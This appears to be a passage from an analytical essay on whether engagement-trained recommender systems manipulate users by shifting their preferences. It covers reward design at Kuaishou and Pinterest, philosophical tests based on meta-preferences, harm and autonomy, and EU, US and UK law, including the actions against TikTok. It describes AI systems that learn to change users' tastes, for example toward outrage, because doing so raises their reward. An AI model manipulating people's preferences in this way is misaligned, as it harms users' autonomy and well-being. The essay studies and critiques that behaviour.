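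Pinterest's reward can depend on how recommendations change the user's interests, but only within a session. If the ten rounds of the gardening example took place in one sitting, a recommender trained on such a reward could learn to show outrage, provided the reward didn't discount later engagement too heavily. It couldn't learn this if the user watched one video a day. Wang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning over longer periods is still difficult in practice because it needs a great deal of interaction data, has to choose from an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from one part of the product to another.

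However, companies consider longer-term outcomes than those their models are trained to optimise. Kuaishou judged OneRec-V2 in a week-long trial, mainly by time spent in the app and a measure of seven-day retention. Time in the main app rose by 0.467% and retention by 0.069%. Pinterest's engineers chose which behaviour to reward partly by checking which behaviours predicted that an occasional user would become active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. These methods could therefore favour a version that shifts preferences within a week or two, though nobody has shown that this has happened at either company.

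OneRec-V2 also learns partly from how people respond to its own recommendations, so it could repeat the myopic Q-learner's mistake of crediting a video for an interest that earlier videos created. The kind of drift that Jiang and colleagues studied can occur without any incentive to change users. They found that it slows or stops if a recommender keeps exploring and has a steady supply of new items. When OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group on the main app, views of newly uploaded videos were 44.7% lower than with its predecessor. This is a move away from their remedy, although an older video can still be new to a user.

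Kuaishou's engineers list their reward's short time horizon as a limitation. They want future versions to optimize long-term value directly, instead of relying on rules that link it to viewing time. If they succeed, recommendations will be able to affect the training reward by changing users' later preferences.

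## Telling welcome preference change from manipulation

If a definition by effect requires only a profitable shift in preferences, it counts a welcome discovery as manipulation. A definition by intent that requires only an aim to cause a shift also counts changes the user asked for. Both kinds of definition therefore need a further condition. The main candidates are that the user doesn't endorse the change, that it harms them, or that it undermines their autonomy, roughly their ability to run their own life.

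### Preferences about one's own preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin combine the two kinds in a small table:

| | Is glad to have this preference | Wishes they didn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes something | Righteous pleasure | Guilty pleasure |
| Dislikes something | Righteous hatred | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. The new taste in the learned shift could be guilty in the same way, or it could be welcome. One user may be pleased to be following politics at last, while another wishes they had stuck to gardening. Both now click on four outrage videos in five, so the platform's records of them look the same. Ashton and Franklin therefore think that causal methods, such as penalizing "unnatural" shifts or removing the incentive to cause them, can't solve the problem alone.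 They argue that only the user's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

Ashton and Franklin use a separate term, *conative preferences*, for what people want their future preferences to be, because someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender can go against conative preferences by changing a taste that someone wanted to keep, or by preserving one that they wanted to outgrow.

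Some evidence suggests that people would act on such wishes if they could. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although no one paid them to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This shows that many people want to use their phones less, but it doesn't show that they want different tastes, since someone can want to watch less outrage without wanting to enjoy it less.

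Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If someone loves comedies but feels faintly that they ought to prefer documentaries, a recommender that acted on the faint feeling would serve them badly. Franklin and colleagues also question the common approach of identifying people's true preferences by asking what they would want with full information and plenty of time to reflect. Trusting one's calm, reflective self is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel their true preferences come out when they are emotional.

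### Consent before a change

People also care about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by learning about it, but not through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues call preferences of this kind *preference-change preferences*. Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation is a deliberate change of someone's preferences by an outside party without that person's permission. The word "deliberate" makes this an intent-based description, but an effect-based definition could also include lack of permission as an extra condition.

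They propose that a recommender able to predict how an item will change a user should ask the user before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents but, as they acknowledge, not about its effect on them. A recommender would have to predict that effect for each user, and such predictions can be badly wrong, as some of the learned user model's estimates of D were. A user who agreed to a wrongly predicted change would not have consented to the change that actually happened.

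A less demanding option is for the platform to tell users what preferences it has inferred. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a recommender infers from a user's viewing that they like 1970s musicals. If the user says this is wrong, the recommender can treat that viewing as an anomaly instead of evidence of a new preference. This needs no forecast but depends on users answering, and Brown notes that many ignore the controls platforms already offer.

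Giving users more control can also prevent welcome discoveries. Brown uses the example of Ellie House, the journalist who realized she was bisexual because of the recommendations she received. If her music app had always asked what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have asked for the "sapphic" playlist. Brown proposes asking questions that help users make such discoveries. For instance, an app could tell users that they often engage with content popular in a certain community and ask whether they want more. Users could also consent to a kind of change without knowing its outcome. For example, a listener might agree to try unfamiliar music but not unfamiliar political content.

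A change that users consent to can still harm other people. If a million people gladly agree to a feed that makes them more hostile to their political opponents, those opponents may suffer. But the platform has not manipulated the users, so a regulator who wanted to prevent the hostility would need a reason other than manipulation.

### Harm compared with a default

Stray and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires harm to other values, which raises the question of how to define harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from an account common in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. They compare the action *a* with a default action *ā*. Leaving out background facts, the harm when *a* leads to outcome *y* is:

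h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

Here y\* stands for each outcome the default might have produced, P is its probability given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. Because of the maximum, only outcomes better than the actual one count, so a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but the first does no harm, while the second kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

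Suppose half of users would be content after a year with a chronological feed, and 80% would be content after a year with either of two recommenders. One recommender may have harmed nobody, while 10% of the other's users are discontented but would have been content with the chronological feed. A randomized trial would not distinguish the two recommenders, because it shows how many people in each group are content, but not how any one person would have fared in another group. From these percentages alone, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues need a causal model to narrow that range.

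With such a model, an engineer could train a system to maximize U − λh, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. At λ = 1, the system accepts one unit of expected harm only if the expected benefit is at least two units.

All of this assumes that the user has one utility function, U. If the recommender changes what the user values, the result depends on which preferences go into U. In the learned shift, suppose that a video's value is the user's chance of clicking on it and that the default is a gardening feed.

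| Preferences used for U | Ten outrage videos | Ten gardening videos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 2.0 | 5.0 | Harm of 3.0 |
| After the shift | 8.0 | 5.0 | Benefit of 3.0 |
| As they are in each round | 6.5 | 5.0 | Benefit of 1.5 |

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that adds a default utility to the causal model. The difficulty remains, since someone still has to assign utilities to the outcomes.

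One option is to measure well-being by something other than preferences, such as sleep or mood. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the usual justification for recommenders, that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, relies on outdated economic theory. If they are right, a user's satisfaction with the new feed doesn't show that it was good for them. But then someone other than the user has to choose the standard. Lost sleep may be a fair measure of the harm a late-night video app does to teenagers, but by that measure the jazz listener who stays up with a new record was harmed too.

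Harm also seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A recommender might trick people into liking exercise, which improves their health, or show someone an honest documentary that leaves them miserable for a month. The trick looks more like manipulation than the documentary does, although only the documentary makes anyone worse off.

### Acting for one's own reasons

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) proposes a test based on autonomy. Online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained. Graff deliberately leaves open whether to call this manipulation. The wrong is closer to negligence, as when a landlord exposes tenants to asbestos. The landlord has wronged them even if nobody can prove that the asbestos made a particular tenant ill or that the landlord wanted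 it to.

On Graff's account, autonomy requires that people be able to act for good reasons and that their decisions fit reasonably well with their broader commitments and plans. Graff's example is a woman who has decided to spend her evenings learning French. A social media feed shows her photos of friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own life, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. The algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photos.

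Using fake news or exploiting a phobia would violate the requirement of good reasons. The concert is a subtler case, because wanting to go out more is a good reason to buy a ticket. Suppose the site had explained that it showed her the advertisement because she seemed to want livelier evenings, and she had agreed on reflection. She would then have acted for a reason, but perhaps not one that fits her plans. One concert hardly matters, but if the feed reaches her in the same mood every week, she never learns French and may stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages.

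Graff gives two reasons to expect this from recommenders. They can detect passing moods from signs such as scrolling and cursor movements, and they exploit any mood that raises the measures they are trained on, whereas a friend who knew about the French would sometimes hold back. The evidence that this happens is weaker. Graff notes, for instance, that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive. Graff therefore treats these features of recommenders as warning signs that call for investigation rather than proof of a wrong.

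This test handles the requested change well, because learning to enjoy mathematics is the user's own project. It also covers content that keeps people scrolling after they meant to stop, which definitions based on preference change miss. But it may misjudge discoveries. House's realization didn't fit how she had seen herself, so a strict coherence requirement would count it against the recommender. Graff allows commitments to change in response to new experiences or insights, so the verdict depends largely on whether an insight changed the person.

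Brown treats self-understanding as part of being authentic, and shows how an apparent insight can be false. In one example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative, so she cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. But the recommender chose the posts mainly because of her London neighbourhood. Brown concludes that platforms should explain what they mean by "users like you", since a match based on location is weak evidence of who someone is.

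The other part of authenticity for Brown is acting on desires one reflectively endorses, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and wishes she were a painter, doesn't meet this condition. Graff thinks endorsement isn't enough, because manipulation or upbringing could have produced all of a person's desires, including those they use to judge the others. A standard example is a wife brought up to put her husband's wishes before her own, who wholeheartedly approves of doing so. If she isn't autonomous, it must be because of how she acquired her desires or what they are. Graff doesn't choose between these explanations, so the account can't settle cases where a user sincerely approves of how the feed has changed them.

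### Which self judges?

Suppose someone with health problems asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use this case to introduce a mathematical model in which people's preferences can change, including through the actions of an AI system.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function rates every action. In this model, a person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another. A person in one state can also rate what the system should do when they are in another.

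The main example is Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist mentioned earlier. He currently rates each showing of conspiracy content −100 and each step without one +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate each showing +100 and each step without one −100. If the recommender stops showing him this content, his original preferences return.

A recommender that maximizes engagement over time in effect adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over H steps, always showing the content earns −100 + 100(H − 1), because only the original Bob rates the first exposure. Never showing it earns 10H. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and the best policy for any longer horizon is also to show him conspiracy content at every step. Over ten steps, the totals are:

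| Whose ratings count | Never show conspiracies | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the person's standards in every state they could reach. Bob's situation is normatively ambiguous because he never wants to see the content in one state and always wants to see it in the other.

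Even if the ratings are accurate, they show that Bob is better off converted only if different selves rate on the same scale and adding up their ratings makes sense. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also worry that selves could rate strategically. If the original Bob had protected himself by rating exposure at −1,000, the best policy would leave him alone for any horizon up to twelve steps.

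Another example makes it less obvious that the original Bob should decide. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once nudged, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on them must treat both cases alike, but many people would side with the energetic Diana, who is the counterpart of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

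Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. Two more examples help show how these objectives fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. Clickbait may get a higher rating now but leave users disillusioned with later recommendations.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
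|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final | The user's at the end | Converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Entrenches existing views; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet; shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
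| Myopic | The user's now, for the next step only | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | The designer has to know which set is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the user could become | Often permits only inaction |

All eight objectives either allow influence that seems undesirable or are too cautious to be of much use. Some of the verdicts are debatable, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that readers may disagree with them. Perhaps an assistant should help Derek, who never expected poetry to make him happy. The examples are also tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

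### Approval before and after

The objective in the last row of the table is the most promising basis for defining manipulation. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the user could become likes it at least as much as inaction. If several policies qualify, the designer rules out any policy if another qualifying policy is better for some self and worse for none.

In the gardening example, the gardening feed counts as inaction. In the learned shift, the user initially values ten outrage videos at 2.0 and ten gardening videos at 5.0, so the original self objects and the policy fails. In the incidental shift, the user values the outrage videos at 6.0 before the change and 8.0 after it, against 5.0 for gardening, so every self approves. These verdicts match the earlier ones about intent because both depend on how outrage compares with gardening under the user's original preferences.

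However, the user in the incidental shift has approved only of the videos, and may enjoy outrage without wanting to become fonder of it. The student in the requested change may rate mathematics videos poorly at first, so a test based on ordinary preferences would rule out the change they asked for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest using reward functions that rate the move from one set of preferences to another, which would bring meta-preferences into the model.

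That suggests a test with two parts: the user accepts this kind of change and this way of bringing it about beforehand, and is glad of the change afterwards, knowing how it happened. The mathematics student passes, and so does the jazz listener if they had agreed to hear unfamiliar music. Bob fails because he objects beforehand, however happy he is later. A user who agreed to try political videos but now regrets the habit also fails.

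The test gives the wrong answer if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins the platform. He approves of staying one both before and after, so a feed that keeps him from changing his mind would pass. Requiring approval from every self he could become fixes this, because the Bob who doesn't believe in conspiracies would object. But almost any action would probably draw an objection from some possible self, such as a version of the student who can't stand mathematics, so the stricter test ends up permitting only inaction.

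A platform could also obtain approval in small steps. The user in the learned shift might accept each small increase in their taste for outrage as it happens, yet have refused the full change if asked at the start. A fair test would therefore ask the user at the start whether they approve of the likely full change, which again requires a good forecast.

Finally, a recommender might change the meta-preferences themselves. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around their proposal this way, and say that nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness can change both. A user's original meta-preferences could serve as a fixed standard, but the system would then keep applying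 them even after the user had outgrown them.

A more practical safeguard is to ask users again, after some weeks away from the recommender, whether they approve of the change in their preferences. Approval that lasts is less likely to come from the feed's immediate influence. Lasting approval isn't conclusive, though, because some effects may outlast the feed that caused them, as the experiment on X suggests.

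## What the law asks for: purpose or effect

Lawmakers have written rules on manipulation without an agreed definition of it. Most of the rules that could apply to recommenders don't require proof that anyone meant to manipulate users. A company's purpose still matters, because lawyers use it as evidence and it can raise the penalty.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of AI practices outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, set out four conditions for the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a):

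- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that people would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

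The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

"Purposefully" seems to require a purpose that "or the effect" seems to make unnecessary. The Commission reconciles the two by including techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody designed them to. The aim can be the system's own. A system may learn manipulative techniques from the many examples in its training data (the Commission cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues for this possibility) or because manipulation earns it better feedback from people. A provider's intent to distort behaviour is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and nobody has to intend harm.

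The ban exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The learned shift hardly looks incidental, since the recommender shows outrage because of how outrage changes the user. The incidental shift does look incidental, but it would be exempt only if the provider had taken those precautions. This condition makes more sense as a rule about who should be liable than as part of a definition of manipulation, because the same videos with the same effect on the same user could count as manipulation or not depending on whether the provider had been careless.

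The article refers to behaviour and decisions, not preferences. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) warned in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, while the law was still a draft, that this left a loophole, because a system could change what people want now and affect their behaviour only much later. They proposed banning the distortion of preferences too, but the final article doesn't include such a ban. The Commission narrows the loophole slightly by counting damage to how people form opinions and beliefs. Even so, a regulator would have to link the change in a user to a decision, and the decision to significant harm.

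The harm condition excludes the jazz listener and the mathematics student, whom a test of effect alone would count as manipulated. It probably also excludes a user who merely grows fonder of outrage. The Commission judges whether harm is significant by factors such as its severity, scale and duration, and the vulnerability of the people affected. It accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, citing addictive design that causes anxiety and then insomnia. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) nevertheless doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long series of chatbot conversations that each seem insignificant. A feed of individually harmless videos presents the same difficulty.

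The failed plan is harder to classify. The staff had the objective, but the article also requires the technique to cause a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and their technique caused none. The Commission takes a looser view, borrowed from consumer law, that the technique only has to be likely to produce the effects or capable of producing them. Even on this view, the article would not cover a plan that could never have worked.

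The Commission mostly illustrates these conditions with chatbots, games and toys, not social media feeds. The example closest to a recommender is a game that analyses children's behaviour and gives them personalized, unpredictable rewards to keep them playing. It falls under a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The Commission contrasts such designs with legitimate efforts to increase engagement, which respect users' autonomy and children's safety and cause no significant harm. An ordinary engagement-based feed would probably count as legitimate unless someone could show serious harm.

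Authorities normally consider how a system affects an average member of the group it targets. This test suits advertising that everyone sees, but a personalized feed may badly affect a few users while hardly affecting the average one. The Commission therefore also allows authorities to examine the effect on particular people.

### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with recommenders more directly. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describes this distortion as happening "either on purpose or in effect". The article mainly targets dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't want, such as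 a hard-to-find cancel button. It doesn't cover practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, as *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out.

Article 34 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks from the design of their services, including their recommenders. These risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on mental well-being, children and elections. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. A platform can break either article without intending to influence anyone.

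In February 2026 the Commission used these articles against TikTok, preliminarily finding the app's addictive design in breach of the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

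In November the Commission made a further preliminary finding, about the recommender behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports officials as saying that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok disputes this finding too.

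In a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Brown's example of the twelve-second view shows the same problem. *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) adds that TikTok may keep suggesting weight-loss videos even after a user presses "Not interested".

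To win this case, the Commission has to show that TikTok inadequately assessed the risk that repeated exposure harms people, or did too little about it. It doesn't have to prove that the feed changed anyone's preferences. Part of the evidence comes from TikTok's own risk assessments, which had identified some of the problems. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report, in which the company accepts that recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. But the report rates all "online engagement risks" together, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so readers can't tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender.

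Amnesty International had reported similar problems. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two of its studies on how TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos into depressive and suicidal content. The Commission also opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024 over addictive design and rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

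### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. Article 10 would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" and apply to every trader with an online interface. Because of the word "likely", authorities could act without proof that anyone had been deceived.

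A change in the definitions may matter as much for recommenders. Unfair-practices law protects people's "transactional decisions". According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal makes clear that these include continuing to use a service, not just purchases. That covers the most common effect of a feed, which is that people keep watching.

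The proposal would also make companies let users switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. It and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Regulators enforcing a rule about features do not have to prove what a company intended or what happened to a particular user.

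The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, criticizes the rule, saying that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. The learned shift supports this second criticism, because a user who has come to enjoy outrage has little reason to switch anything off.

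The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. Because lost time counts, the estimate covers people like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who keeps scrolling after they meant to stop even though their preferences haven't changed.

### US consumer law and the social media trials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices without having to prove intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

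Evidence of intent is still useful. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC publicized internal documents describing unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Even without these documents, the FTC could have argued that the design misled people, but the documents made it much harder for Amazon to call the confusion an accident.

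In the US trials over social media, the users' lawyers have relied on similar evidence. The Chinese newspaper report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) describes the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had addicted her from childhood. According to testimony, she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. Her lawyers produced a 2015 Meta document about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on the platform. In March 2026 the Los Angeles court found Meta and Google liable for psychological harm and awarded $6 million.

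The judge had earlier allowed the users in these cases to sue for negligence but not under product liability law. To prove negligence, a user must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. K.G.M. therefore didn't have to prove that anyone wanted to make her ill. The 2015 document was useful because it suggested that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, which makes harm to them easier to foresee.

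In a parallel group of federal cases, the judge allowed some claims that the platforms were defective products, for example because they lacked adequate parental controls. But in 2023 she dismissed claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement. She relied on Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for publishing other people's content. A US court may therefore never decide whether a recommender manipulated anyone.

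Four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta, which they accuse of deliberately making Facebook and Instagram addictive to minors and hiding the damage to their mental health. Meta's knowledge matters more to a claim of concealment than to one of negligent design, because to prove concealment the states have to compare what Meta told the public with what it knew.

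### Market manipulation in the US and the UK

Financial law shows the difference an intent requirement makes. In 2011 the trader Michael Coscia used software to place large orders that he planned to cancel, so that other traders would misjudge supply and demand and fill his small orders at prices that favored him. An honest trader may also cancel an order after changing their mind, and the cancellation looks the same on the screen.

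US law bans placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it, so prosecutors had to prove what Coscia meant to do. They showed that on one exchange, other traders had filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The jury convicted him in 2015.

The UK regulator had already fined him about $900,000 for using the strategy on a London exchange. It described his conduct as deliberate, but under the UK's civil rules it only had to show that the orders gave a false or misleading impression of the market. If a trading program had learned the strategy by itself, the UK rule would still have applied, while US prosecutors would have struggled to find anyone with the necessary intent.

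| Rule | Requires intent? | Where state of mind still matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | An objective can stand in for an effect |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | No | Fines require intent or negligence |
| FTC rules on unfairness and deception | No | Some civil penalties require knowledge |
| Negligence in California | No | Punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud |
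| US market manipulation | Generally yes | Recklessness is enough under some provisions |
| UK civil market abuse | No | Criminal offences require intent, knowledge or recklessness |

### Unplanned harm and ordinary influence

The best argument for effect tests is that a recommender can do serious harm that nobody intended. Krook describes a British case in which a coroner found that self-harm content recommended by Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to a teenager's death. It would be strange if the law could respond only after proof that an engineer intended the harm.

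The ITIF's complaint about books and television is the usual objection, and it is valid against a test based only on use or engagement. Legislators have mostly responded by adding conditions such as significant harm, or by weighing harms against benefits, as the FTC does. Those conditions are hard to apply when the user's preferences change. In the learned shift, the outrage videos are a loss by the user's original preferences and a gain by their later ones, so a regulator would have to choose which preferences to use before weighing harm against benefit.

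An intent test avoids punishing a platform whose users would have changed anyway, or whose influence nobody could have anticipated. In Coscia's case, it also protected honest traders who cancel orders. But it rewards companies for not finding out what their systems do. Meta's 2015 document was useful to K.G.M.'s lawyers, but a company that never studies how its feed affects teenagers has no such document to hand over.

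Rules that depend on knowledge can have the same problem. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. But as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, traders would not have to process extra personal data to identify minors. This is sensible because companies would otherwise collect more data about children, but it also means that a trader who knows less has fewer obligations.

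### Wilful blindness, recklessness and foreseeability

US courts can partly address deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoid the truth as if they knew it. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager might meet this test by cancelling a follow-up study after reading early results that suggest a feed makes teenagers fonder of self-harm content. A manager who never commissioned a study would not meet it, because they had no such belief.

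Recklessness, the standard Baron applies to manipulators, is easier to prove because it doesn't require showing that someone took steps to avoid knowing. But the criminal-law version requires awareness of the risk, so it also doesn't cover a manager who never thought about the risk.

Foreseeability closes this gap by asking what a reasonable company would have anticipated. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for negligence in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

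B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $300,000 design change would spare each of a million users a 0.1% chance of harm worth $500. The expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $500,000, so leaving the design alone would be negligent. The expected harm to any one user is only 50 cents, which explains why a risk can seem trivial to engineers who think about a typical user.

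The European Commission's AI Act guidelines also use foreseeability. Authorities should consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm and whether it took appropriate measures. Harm doesn't count if it comes from outside causes that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as when events in someone's own life make them depressed. This gives providers much of the protection of an intent test without requiring proof of what the provider intended.

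Foreseeability also has weaknesses as a test. Harm looks more predictable once it has happened, so a court may blame a company for missing one warning among thousands. As with oblique intent, whether the harm was foreseeable also depends on whether one describes it as happening to some users or to a particular user. What a reasonable company could foresee depends on published research, which platforms can hinder by refusing access to their data.

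Article 34 of the DSA goes further by making the assessment itself a legal duty. A very large platform that doesn't do one breaks the law, whatever effect its feed has. This removes most of the incentive to stay ignorant of that effect, and I think it suits recommenders better than a pure intent test or a pure effect test, because preference change is so hard to measure. But it also gives platforms a new incentive to measure the wrong thing. TikTok says it tries to avoid showing a run of similar videos on themes that are allowed but may become harmful with repetition. Yet, as Isola points out, its risk rating draws on how many rule-breaking videos it removed, which doesn't measure whether users still get repeated permitted videos on the same theme.
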